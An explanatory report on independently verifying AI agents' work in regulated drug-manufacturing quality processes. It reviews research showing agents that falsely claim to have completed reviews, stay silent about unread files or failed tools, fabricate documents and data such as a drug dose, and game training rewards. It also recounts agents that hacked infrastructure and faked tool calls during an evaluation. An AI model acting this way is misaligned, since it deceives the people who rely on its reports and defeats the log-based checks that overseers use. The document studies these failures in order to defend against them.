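# Independent verification of AI agents' work and self-reports in regulated quality processes

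## Regulated quality work and what AI agents do in it

Regulations require drug manufacturers to record what they do, have a second person check much of it, and keep the records ready for inspectors. This recording, checking and approving is quality work. Some manufacturers have begun to give parts of it to AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as file readers, databases and code. Independent verification means that a person or system that did not do the work checks it without relying on the agent's own account. Device makers, testing laboratories and other regulated firms also face the problem of verifying agents' work, but it is easiest to study in drug manufacturing, which has the most explicit rules.

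Regulators group those rules under the label GxP, for "good practice", where the x stands for the field, such as manufacturing, laboratory studies or clinical trials. The US rules for making drugs are called current good manufacturing practice, or CGMP, and are in parts 210 and 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978) contains the full text of part 211 and is available in eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. Part 211 gives a central role to the quality unit, the part of a firm that must approve or reject procedures, records and batches, separately from production.

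### Why a batch's release rests on its records

A patient cannot tell by sight, smell or touch whether a tablet is sound. The manufacturer cannot test every tablet either, because testing destroys it. A firm might test 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's public guide *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*. If a fault lasting a few minutes left 2,000 tablets with too little of the drug, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 90 per cent of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). If 20,000 tablets were bad, or one in every hundred, the sample would still miss them all in more than a third of cases.

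The rest of the assurance has to come from how the firm made the batch, including whether the materials were right, the equipment was clean and calibrated, the staff were trained, and the steps were done in order. Once the batch is made, only records can show this. Under US law, according to the FDA guide, a drug made outside CGMP counts as "adulterated" even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself, and the agency can ask a court to seize it without direct evidence of a defect. A false entry in a batch record is therefore serious, because the record is most of the evidence for the quality of the 1,999,900 tablets that nobody tested.

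Regulators therefore judge the records themselves against data integrity criteria known as ALCOA+. A record should be attributable (a reader can tell who made it), legible, contemporaneous (made at the time of the work), original and accurate. The plus stands for complete, consistent, enduring and available. Part 211 does not use the acronym, but it has many of the same requirements. Firms must document production steps "at the time of performance", include all the data from every test in laboratory records, and keep either the originals or true copies. An electronic system adds an audit trail, a time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted a record. Before a firm relies on a system or process, it validates it by gathering documented evidence that it works as intended.

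### One batch, from master record to release

In an invented example, a firm plans a batch of 2 million tablets, each of which should hold 10 milligrams of active ingredient. Before anyone weighs anything, the firm needs a master production record, the recipe for every batch of that product and size. The record lists each component and its weight (here, 20 kilograms of the active ingredient), the full manufacturing instructions, the tests and specifications, and the theoretical yield, with the limits outside which the firm must investigate (here, 97 and 101 per cent). Under the eCFR text, one person must prepare, date and sign the record by hand, and a second person must independently check, date and sign it. The quality unit must approve the procedures and specifications that go into the record.

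For each batch, the firm then makes an accurate copy of the master record, and someone checks, dates and signs the copy. Operators fill it in as they work, and the completed copy is the executed batch record. It identifies the equipment, the lot of every component, the weights, the results of tests during production, the labels, the actual yield, and the people who performed and checked each significant step. When an operator dispenses the 20 kilograms, a second person examines the container to confirm that the quality unit released the material, that the weight agrees with the record and that the label is right. A second person also verifies the addition of the ingredient to the mix and the calculation of the yield.

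Automated equipment can replace one of the two people in these steps, provided that the firm checks the equipment under a written programme and one person confirms that it did the operation properly. This exception covers weighing, adding components, calculating yield, cleaning logs and the significant steps in the batch record. It does not cover the two signatures on the master record or the quality unit's review before release. In 1978 the regulations had already begun to distinguish the work in which a machine may replace a person, but the exception's current wording comes from later amendments, notably those of 2008.

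The laboratory tests its sample against the final specification, including the identity and strength of the active ingredient. The analyst initials or signs each test. A second person signs to show that they have reviewed "the original records" for accuracy, completeness and compliance. Those records include the graphs, charts and spectra from the instruments, so the reviewer has to read more than the analyst's summary.

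Suppose the sample passes but the press has delivered 1.88 million tablets, 94 per cent of the theoretical yield. That is a deviation, a departure from an approved procedure or limit, which the firm must record and, if significant, investigate. Part 211 requires a thorough investigation of a yield outside its limits, even if the firm has already shipped the batch. The investigator looks at the press's maintenance history and the contents of the dust extractor, and concludes that a worn seal let powder escape. The investigation must also cover other batches the same failure may have affected, which in this case means six more that ran on the press after its last service. Part 211 names no separate signatory for the written conclusions, but the investigation becomes part of the batch record, which the quality unit must approve. The quality unit also has the authority to review whether errors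 were fully investigated.

The follow-up is usually called corrective and preventive action (CAPA). The firm replaces the seal, adds a seal inspection to the maintenance schedule, and watches the yield of the next batches to see whether the fix worked. MHRA's *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses* (2026), a post from the UK medicines regulator, describes good CAPA as finding the genuine root cause from evidence, assessing the impact proportionately, acting on the cause instead of the symptom, and verifying the effect. The firm sends any change to a procedure that affects the drug's quality back to the quality unit for approval.

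The last step is release, in which the quality unit reviews all the production and control records for the batch, including the yield investigation, and approves or rejects it. The tablets stay in quarantine until then.

### Work product, report and execution log

An AI agent works in a loop, unlike a chatbot that answers one question. The language model processes its instructions and generates a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or query a database. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model generates a final message and stops.

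Suppose the firm gives the yield investigation to such an agent, with read access to the batch records and the maintenance system. The agent produces a draft investigation report that names the worn seal as the root cause. This draft is the work product. The agent also writes a closing message saying that it checked all six other batches and found normal yields. This message is the agent's report, its account of what it did and found. If the firm set up the software to keep an execution log, it also has a record of the agent's tool calls and their results. In this example, the log shows that the agent opened four of the six batch records. The other two requests returned an error, and the agent did not try again.

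The statement about six batches is then an unfaithful claim, meaning one that the execution log contradicts or does not support. The root cause may still be correct, so an investigator who knows the press might look at the seal, agree with the draft, and never learn that the agent did not check two batches. An agent may also accurately report everything it opened and still draw the wrong conclusion. Comparing the report with the log shows what the agent did, but confirming that the seal was worn requires external evidence, such as the part itself or a service record in a system that the agent cannot alter.

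In practice, an agent's work product and its self-report are often in the same document. An investigation report normally lists the records the investigator reviewed. If the agent writes that passage, the quality unit approves its claim about six batches along with the rest of the report, and the claim becomes part of the batch's official history. The execution log may be on a server that nobody in the quality unit has ever opened. The log can show that a file reached the model, but not that the model took proper account of an entry on page 40.

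### What firms use AI for in 2026

The quality tasks that suit an agent consist mostly of text. An agent can draft a procedure or a specification from earlier ones. It can read a deviation description and propose a class, such as minor or critical, which affects how deeply the firm investigates. It can check an executed batch record for blank fields, values outside their limits and missing second signatures. It can turn the written requirements for a new computer system into validation tests, each with steps and an expected result.

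Regulators and industry bodies have documented several similar uses, though they mostly refer to "generative AI" and do not distinguish agents from simpler drafting tools. The *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) lists uses that companies discussed with EU regulators, including drafting regulatory submissions and technical documents, answering queries, and supporting manufacturing processes. It does not give the number of companies. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, from the drug makers' international federation, IFPMA, describes generative AI that proposes text for required reports and helps with trend analysis, always with a trained person in the loop. At a workshop of the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), Sanofi showed how it uses generative AI in writing annual product quality reviews, and Roche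 showed how the technology speeds up its handling of deviations.

It is hard to say how common this is. ISPE surveys digital manufacturing nearly every year and typically gets around 400 responses. In the edition that closed in early 2025, AI and machine learning had the most pilot projects of the 19 technologies covered, but relatively few implementations at any scale (Canzoneri, Heesakkers and colleagues, 2025, *Pharma 4.0*). *Pharma 4.0™ and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Redmond's informal summary of a December 2025 ISPE panel, cites the survey for the figure that nearly 30 per cent of companies were stuck in pilot mode. This seems to describe their digital programmes generally, not AI alone. In mid-2026, *ISPE AI Summit and AI Guide* (Kantor, 2026), an article in the society's magazine, still described projects that stall at the pilot stage, with an estimated failure rate "as high as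 80%". The article gives no method for the estimate, so it should carry little weight.

A more recent survey by the market research firm GlobalData, reported in Indian Pharma Post's *AI moves from experimentation to enterprise tool across pharma value chain*, covered 157 pharmaceutical professionals. Of these, 34 per cent said their organisations had AI in place for particular functions, and another 25 per cent were running pilots. The uses they valued most were drug discovery, clinical trial design and medical writing, which mostly take place outside the factory. None of these figures measures how many firms let an agent investigate a deviation or review a batch record.

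The regulators on Redmond's panel had not yet inspected any high-risk AI in batch-release decisions. The panel classed documentation support and deviation summaries separately, as uses with "lower regulatory risk". Their direct risk is lower because a summary does not itself release a batch, but this is less reassuring in an industry where release depends on documents. A quality reviewer who reads a summary of the yield deviation instead of the underlying records is basing the release decision partly on that summary.

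Poor AI-written documents have already reached regulators. MHRA describes responses to its inspections that cite MHRA guidance which does not exist, and one response of more than 90 pages that failed to address the deficiencies inspectors had found. In another case, an inaccurate AI-generated response to a deficiency that affected patient safety raised the time for review and reply from around 4 hours to over 20. MHRA's post describes individual cases, gives no rate, and does not specify whether the firms used agents or ordinary chatbots. In 2026, the US FDA sent the manufacturer Purolea a warning letter over documents the firm had created with AI. European regulators are revising their rules on computerised systems (Annex 11). They had also proposed in a draft Annex 22 to keep generative AI out of critical manufacturing uses, but were reconsidering that position in mid-2026, according to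 EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*.

### When a firm may rely on an agent

No one in authority disputes that people are responsible for work done with AI. Tina Kiang, who directs the FDA's division for drug quality regulations and guidance, told a conference that AI is still software and that "decisions are made by people" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing*). The quality unit controls how a firm uses the output. A signature establishes who answers for a mistake, but the person who signs still needs grounds for believing the document. Firms therefore need to know when they may rely on what an agent produced, or on what it says it did.

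Repeating all of the agent's work would be a safe way to verify it, but would remove most of the reason for using the agent. The eCFR text contains two older compromises. For computer systems, firms must check inputs and outputs for accuracy, with the degree and frequency of checking based on the system's complexity and reliability. For raw materials, a manufacturer may accept the supplier's report of analysis in place of its own full testing if it runs at least one specific identity test itself and establishes the reliability of the supplier's analyses by validating the results at appropriate intervals.

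The supplier rule is close to what a firm needs for an agent, since both cases involve trusting an account of work the firm did not watch. Its first condition carries over fairly well, since the firm can look up one decisive fact itself, such as the yields of the six other batches. The second condition is harder to apply to an agent. A supplier that runs the same assay on the same chemical every month builds a history relevant to the next lot, but an agent that has investigated ten deviations correctly has met ten different problems, and the eleventh may involve a record system it has never opened or an error message it does not mention.

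## How AI agents misreport their own work

An error message that an agent leaves out of its report is normally still in its execution log, so researchers can measure how often reports and logs disagree. Several groups have done this since late 2025, mostly with agents that write or review software, and found unfaithful claims in a large share of reports. The rates vary widely with the task, the model and the instructions, so the figures mean little unless readers know how each group obtained them.

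### Reviews that stop before the last file

Much quality work consists of reading a set of records and reporting on them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test of this kind of work. Three of its five tasks concern code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of infrastructure settings (100 files) and a go/no-go decision on releasing a payments service (221 files). The other two concern documents: vetting 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off and turning a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a planning brief.

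The agent must write a one-page brief and describe how it scoped its review. Nothing prevents it from doing the job properly. The tools work, the prompts do not encourage shortcuts, and the files for each task fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of every proprietary model tested.

The researchers ran eight proprietary models in their makers' software and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, in Anthropic's coding tool. Each model attempted each task 20 times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

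A program then searched the tool results in each run's log. It counted a file as "touched" if the model had received at least one line that appeared in no other file. A filename in a directory listing did not count, but one such line from a keyword search did, however long the file was. Even under this lenient rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9 per cent.

A separate language model compared the agent's brief and closing message with the list of untouched files. It found that the agent had disclosed the omission of these files in 152 of the 774 incomplete runs, said nothing about it in 213, and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading, and together they make up 80.4 per cent of the incomplete runs. The share ranged from 59.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models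 in the Claude and GPT families were no more likely than weaker ones to disclose that they had left files untouched.

These verdicts depend on a language model's judgement, but they are fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the judging eight times, 91 per cent of the runs received the same verdict every time. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed completeness or said nothing, a distinction that does not affect the 80.4 per cent figure.

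Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proof files and reported reading all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 payment modules and described its review as covering all of them, "not a sample". The only seeded defect it missed was in one of the 46 modules it had not opened.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because every statement in the report may be true. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not put its text into the model's input. The type of misreporting also varies by model. Grok-4.6 did not disclose the gap in 54 runs and falsely claimed completeness in only 8, while Claude Opus 5 made 36 false claims and had no silent omissions. A check that looks only for false statements would miss most of Grok's misleading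 reports.

An agent can report incomplete work honestly. In another run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and that the main gap was the 113 unread proofs in one folder, so a reader of the report knows which files still need review.

### Defects in the unread files

Each task contained one to four seeded defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off or a backup job that reports success while failing. The researchers recorded in advance which lines an agent would need to read to find each defect. They then counted the defects the agents missed, grouped by what the agents had reported about their coverage.

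| Coverage and report | Runs | Seeded defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Files left out, gap admitted | 152 | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Files left out, gap not mentioned | 213 | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Files left out, complete review claimed | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Some of this difference may come from the mix of tasks and models, since the comparison pools all of them. The miss rate was highest among agents that admitted their review was incomplete, probably in part because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to find. An admission is no sign of good work, but readers can use it to avoid mistaking an absence of findings for a clean result.

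Whether agents reported a defect depended most on whether they had read the relevant text. Agents reported 83.2 per cent of the defects when all the relevant lines had reached the model, and 1.8 per cent when some had not. Even with all those lines in their input, they failed to report about one defect in six. Touching every file also doesn't show that an agent read most of the text, since in 17.8 per cent of the runs where it touched every file, it read less than half.

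One remedy is to divide the reading among subagents, which the main agent starts and assigns parts of the task. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 additional runs with six models, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9 to 97.3 per cent, and the share of seeded defects reported from 49.9 to 69.6 per cent. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 of the 600 runs in each half.

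The agent did not get better at reporting the remaining gaps. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent. Across all runs, misleading reports still fell from 46 to about 31 per cent, because fewer reviews had gaps. Subagents improved the work, but a reader still could not rely on the agent to point out what it had skipped.

### Unfaithful claims in ordinary software work

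The OverclaimBench tasks are demanding by design, while *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers everyday use. The researchers took 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents, and selected one report per session where they could. They had 435 reports after removing those that were out of scope or that they could not classify.

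One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another checked the result. They did not count a claim as unfaithful just because nobody had tested it, and they left claims with missing evidence unresolved. By this standard, 162 of the reports (37.24 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

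To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues sorted a separate set of 339 claims into four categories, which later guided the design of their automatic checker, FaithDetector. A user had challenged each claim, and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. The set therefore includes only errors that somebody noticed, and unnoticed errors may be distributed differently across the categories.

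Overstated task success accounts for 235 of the 339 claims (69.3 per cent). In one case, a developer needed an agent to update a pull request (a proposed set of code changes awaiting approval). The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the pull request had not changed, because it tracked a branch in a contributor's copy of the repository and the agent had uploaded the work to a new branch in the main repository.

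Another 45 claims (13.3 per cent) misreport observations. One agent ran a code checker, filtered the output down to a line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and reported "All clean". The checker can print the same line when it has found errors, and a later check found a formatting error.

In 28 claims (8.3 per cent), the agent misattributed evidence, taking a real result from one thing and crediting it to another. In one case, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health result was for an older version that was still running, and the new one had not started.

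The remaining category, faulty technical explanations, has 42 claims (12.4 per cent; the shares total more than 100 per cent because some claims belong to two categories). In one case, an agent was investigating why an application played no sound. An assessment it had delegated raised the possibility that one audio component was not receiving a signal. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that this component carries no audio data. No observation had isolated the component as the cause, and neither did later tests.

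All four errors could occur in the yield investigation from the invented example. An agent might report the investigation complete after saving the draft where the quality unit would never see it. It might report that there were no alarms after filtering an equipment log, or cite the service record of the neighbouring press. It might also find that the seal was overdue for replacement and name it as the root cause without evidence that it had leaked. This last error would probably do the most damage, because the firm would base its corrective action on it and the real fault would remain.

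The agents in these cases had generally done real work. The 225 tests passed, and the old version of the service was healthy. A reviewer who looks only for signs of effort or a passing test would therefore miss the problem, and also has to check whether the test covers the claim. In another case, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated client instead of the real one. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. The agent should have reported that the plugin started with a simulated client and had not yet been tried with the real one.

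### When a tool fails or a file is missing

An agent in a regulated firm will sometimes encounter a locked record, a scanned page it cannot read or a database that is down. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, built such obstacles into 200 tasks and tested 11 models on them, all from 2025 or earlier. "Upward" in the title refers to a subordinate misleading a superior.

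Their definition uses a function Φ that equals 1 if a task succeeded and 0 if it failed. With g for the goal, τ for the full record of the agent's actions and R for its final report, upward deception occurs when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

The left side can exceed the right only if the report implies success and the record shows failure. The definition does not refer to intent, despite the word "deception".

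When the researchers disabled the file-reading tool, the agents answered without mentioning the failure in an average of 62.5 per cent of cases, ranging from 27.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi-k2. When the file opened but lacked the necessary information, the average was 76.4 per cent. In other tasks, the requested file was unreadable, but the same folder contained a readable file with a similar name. The agents used the wrong file without saying so in 53.6 per cent of cases. An agent that cannot open the approved version of a specification could similarly take its limits from an old draft.

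The most serious result came from tasks in which the agent had to download a document that did not exist. In 45 per cent of cases, agents wrote a file themselves and passed it off as the download. The researchers did not count a file if it contained any hint that it was artificial. In one example, an agent gave a specific dose for the blood thinner Xarelto, although its log showed that it had found none. In other cases, agents invented entire documents, including medical records, saved them under the requested names and analysed them as if they were genuine.

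Guo and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge the answers, although it was also one of the models tested. The models are now old, so the experiments on instructions may be more useful today than the rates. Telling the agent not to guess and to report problems helps, but not enough to rely on. In three of the models, it reduced the rate of non-disclosure from 64–83 per cent to 25–50 per cent.

Many of the tasks also required answers in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When the researchers removed this requirement, the rate of undisclosed failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 per cent in one model, from 95 to 72.5 per cent in another and from 87.5 to 52.5 per cent in a third. Quality documents have many mandatory fields and fixed choices. Allowing "could not determine" as a valid entry might prevent some undisclosed failures, though the researchers did not test this.

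### What developers report about newer models

When AI developers release a major new model, they publish a system card describing the tests they ran before release. In recent cards, developers treat false claims of completion as a known problem. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a substantial improvement in how the model discloses bad or lazy work. This is compatible with OverclaimBench, where Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate of the 12 models, though that rate was still 59 per cent of its incomplete reviews. Anthropic also examined summaries of more than a million training transcripts and found a surprising number in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. People who tried the model before release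 complained of unsupported claims, sometimes based on fabricated data. The model often retracted these claims later.

According to the same card, internal reports and early measurements suggested that Opus 5 can pass on a subagent's claims to the user without verifying them. If a firm has one agent read batch records and another write the summary, an inaccurate claim by the first agent may reach the quality unit under the second agent's name.

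Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the new model falsely claimed to have completed a task less often than its predecessors. Anthropic also acknowledged that its automated audit had relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together, where a user is least likely to follow the work step by step. A blog post by Digital Applied (2026) quotes a larger improvement from the June card for Fable 5, which gave dishonest summaries of code in 4.6 per cent of cases, against 65.2 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.6. These figures are second-hand and cover only one kind of summary. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled the reader in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews.

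OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more than GPT-5.5 had. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI counted roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour for GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra, as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover many kinds of behaviour, so they don't measure how often Astra falsely reports that it has finished.

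A firm should expect misreporting to change with each release, and sometimes to get worse. Developers choose their own tests, and a lower rate of misreporting on those tests does not show how often an agent will misreport its work on a new task.

### Why agents misreport

The best-supported explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. After a language model has learned from text, developers train it further by scoring its answers and adjusting it towards those that score well. If the person or program scoring an answer does not check the work behind a convincing summary, a false claim of completion can score higher than an honest admission that the work is unfinished. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose.

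Smyth and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, its earlier model o3 made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also cite experiments in which training on human feedback improved models' ability to convince evaluators more than it improved their correctness. Many training methods give one score to an entire run, so a false statement in a run that looks successful receives the same reward as the rest of the run.

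If rewards cause the problem, changing them should reduce it. OpenAI tried this by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The results suggest that this works only in a narrow range of cases. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 always disclosed the problem when the requested download did not exist, but when the file reader was broken, it failed to disclose this in 62.5 per cent of cases. The GPT-5.6 models came after this change in training, but they still misled the reader in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench, even though those reviews were long rather than impossible to complete.

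Another explanation is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. If the training tasks were short enough for the model always to finish them, every report of completion would have been true, and no score would have distinguished doing the work from saying it was done. The difference would appear only later, on a task with 500 files. Smyth and colleagues found that smaller and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, which supports this explanation but fits specification gaming equally well, since a false claim saves more effort on a long task. Nobody in these studies ran the training experiment that would distinguish the two explanations.

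Guo and colleagues suggest that terse error messages contribute to misreporting. When a tool fails, the model often receives a short line of text, such as "file not found", with no instruction about what to do next. The model then continues as though the failure were minor and makes up plausible content to fill the gap. This would explain why explicit instructions to report problems help.

AI agents may also misreport what a document says when it resembles a familiar one. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that approved it, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a standard argument and reproduced it instead of checking the text. Batch records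 are also highly standardised, and reviewers often need to notice an entry that departs slightly from the usual wording.

None of these explanations requires an intent to deceive. Intent makes little practical difference to a quality unit, because the record contains the same false sentence either way, but it matters more for the security of the log. In a 2026 incident, agents being tested at OpenAI hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. An investigation by the evaluation group METR, cited by Smyth and colleagues, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. All the figures above depend on comparing agents' reports with their logs, and an agent that can write to its own log can undermine that comparison.

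### How far the figures carry over to quality records

Neither OverclaimBench nor the study by Yang and colleagues used pharmaceutical, laboratory or clinical documents. Guo and colleagues included medicine among their eight scenarios but gave no separate result for it. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often an agent would misreport a deviation investigation.

The OverclaimBench rates are probably too high for small tasks, such as a yield investigation with seven batch records. The researchers designed the benchmark's tasks to demand thorough reading, spread the evidence over many files, and refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. An annual product review that draws on several hundred records is closer to the benchmark. There is little reason to expect agents to read prose more carefully than code. In the two document tasks, which had the largest sets of files,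 the agents read the smallest share of the files.

The 37.24 per cent figure from everyday coding work has different limits. SWE-chat covers public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, and Yang and colleagues do not present the figure as a rate for the whole collection. The figure also counts any unfaithful claim, including a wrong total that affects nothing, whereas OverclaimBench measures only whether the agent read the files. The two figures therefore cannot confirm each other.

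Small changes to the instructions can shift the rates considerably. Claude Opus 5 left 61 of 100 reviews incomplete under the ordinary OverclaimBench prompts. In the later experiment, the model was also instructed to do all the work itself and not use subagents, and it left 28 incomplete, although it had not used subagents in the ordinary runs either. The researchers did not design the experiments for this comparison, but the results suggest that a rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another, even with the same model and files.

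Software and quality records may differ most in how people discover a false claim. In many of the coding cases, the user ran the program, it failed, and the user challenged the agent. Sorting out the problem then took 4.3 further user turns on average. The false statement about the six other batches in the yield investigation would cause no such failure and might stay in the file until someone opened the two records the agent had not opened.

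## What makes evidence independent of the agent

The reviewer has to check the yield investigation against something the agent did not write, such as the execution log or the two unopened batch records, because rereading the investigation would not expose its false statement about the six other batches.

Nuclear regulators, software engineers and financial auditors dealt with the same problem in human work long before AI agents existed. Their rules cover who does the check, what information the checker uses, and who the checker answers to. A check can meet the rules on two of these points and still fail to find any errors.

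### Who checks, what they use and who they answer to

The US rules for nuclear power plants are the clearest about who may check work. *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, the part of the Code of Federal Regulations that the industry calls Appendix B, requires people other than those who did the work to inspect it. People other than the original designers must also check each design, but they may work for the same organisation. They can review the design, test it, or redo the calculation with a different or simpler method.

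Requiring a second engineer to check a drawing works because the two engineers have different training and habits. Two copies of one language model have the same training, so a second copy that checks the agent's draft with the same instructions and files will probably misread the same entries the agent did, even if the firm calls it a separate checker.

Software engineers treat independence as a matter of degree. The 2004 edition of standard 1012 from IEEE, a professional body for engineers, described five arrangements for checking software (IEEE, 2005). IEEE (2025) has since revised the standard. In the strictest arrangement, a separate organisation with its own management and budget does the checking, and regulations generally require this where a software failure could kill people. In a looser arrangement, the developer's own staff check their colleagues' work. They know the system well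 but can miss an error because they make the same assumptions that led the developers to miss it. Their colleagues may also put pressure on them, and the development group can divert their budget.

Auditors have the clearest rules about information. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Under its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, auditors may ask a company's staff whether a control works, but they also need evidence from elsewhere to conclude that it does. They should give more weight to evidence they obtain directly than to evidence that reaches them through someone else, and more to a knowledgeable outside source than to the company's own files alone.

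By this standard, an agent's report is an answer to an inquiry, and so is its reply when a reviewer asks whether it opened all six records. The reply may be right and may prompt a correction, but it comes from the same source as the original claim.

Who the checker answers to matters most when work is late. Appendix B requires quality staff to report to a level of management that gives them enough independence from cost and schedule. This guards against a problem the National Academies describe, where tight deadlines and budgets can lead managers to cut independent verification when they should be expanding it. Drug makers have a quality unit for the same reason.

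If the checker is a language model, its independence depends partly on who writes its instructions and sets its pass mark. A production department with a backlog of deviations could loosen both until fewer drafts failed, even if the model came from another company and had access to every record. A similar conflict of interest arises when the firm that sells the agent also sells the software that checks it. Auditors who use the work of a company's specialist must assess whether the company can significantly affect the specialist's judgement, for instance through employment or a contract. A drug maker could apply the same test to its checking software and to the auditors who later examine the arrangement.

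A quality reviewer who reads only the agent's draft knows only what the agent wrote, so the check is not independent, even though the reviewer is a different person from the author and reports to a different manager.

### How a shared source defeats a check

Suppose 10 per cent of an agent's claims are wrong, and a checker misses 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 are wrong and the checker misses 10, or 1 per cent of all claims.

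Now suppose the agent took the yield limits from a superseded master record, in which the lower limit was 95 per cent instead of 97. It reports a batch with a 96 per cent yield as normal. A checker given the same file confirms the finding, because 96 per cent is within the limits in that file. If the checker misses 80 per cent of the agent's errors for reasons like this, 80 of the 100 wrong claims, or 8 per cent of all claims, go undetected.

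In general,

P(error escapes) = P(claim is wrong) × P(checker misses it, given that it is wrong).

The checker's miss rate has to be measured on the kinds of error this agent makes, including those that come from a source the agent and checker share. A firm might test its checker on unrelated mistakes, such as mistyped dates, and find that it misses 10 per cent. If 10 per cent of the agent's claims are wrong, the firm would then expect 1 per cent of all claims to be errors that escape. The true figure could be 8 per cent if the errors come from a shared file and the checker misses 80 per cent of them. Even if only a quarter of the errors came from that file, the checker would miss 27.5 per cent of errors overall (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 80), and 2.75 per cent of claims would be errors that escape.

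Adding checkers helps only if they have different information. A second checker that opened the approved master record and missed 10 per cent of the remaining errors would reduce the 8 per cent to 0.8 per cent. A checker that read the superseded copy might catch almost none of those errors. Under PCAOB rules, auditors cannot make up for poor-quality evidence by collecting more of the same type.

### What an agent's own check is worth

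Agents often test their work before reporting that it is finished, and a report that mentions tests is more persuasive. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much these tests reveal. They studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer, on tasks from the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark.

Language models first marked the point in each run when the agent had a complete solution, then classified the result of whatever check the agent made next. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh system and ran the benchmark's official test. This let them compare the agent's verdict on its solution with the test result.

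The agents checked their solutions in 99.53 per cent of cases. When a check found an error, the solution was wrong 92.65 per cent of the time. But the checks detected only 61.43 per cent of the wrong solutions, and when a check found no error, the solution was correct only 51.52 per cent of the time.

A clean result was such weak evidence partly because most first solutions were wrong. Correct solutions passed the agents' checks about 90 per cent of the time, and at most 39 per cent of wrong ones did. These averages imply that roughly three in ten first solutions were correct. If nine in ten had been correct, a clean result from the same checks would have been right about 95 per cent of the time. A firm therefore cannot judge how reliable an agent's "all checks passed" is unless it knows how often the agent's drafts are right, and it needs another source of evidence to find that out.

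Self-checking is still useful. The agents repaired only 49.36 per cent of the errors they detected, but their work after the first solution raised the share of correct solutions by an average of 25.4 percentage points. An agent that reports a problem in its own work is usually right, so a reviewer should take the warning seriously. The percentages will differ for quality documents because the tasks were computing problems. All ten agents also ran inside the same software, which may have encouraged them to check.

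### A second reader of the log

Agents often receive evidence that they do not use, and the execution log still contains it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of them, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those cases, no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged some deviation in 31 per cent of the runs, but no response removed the underlying error.

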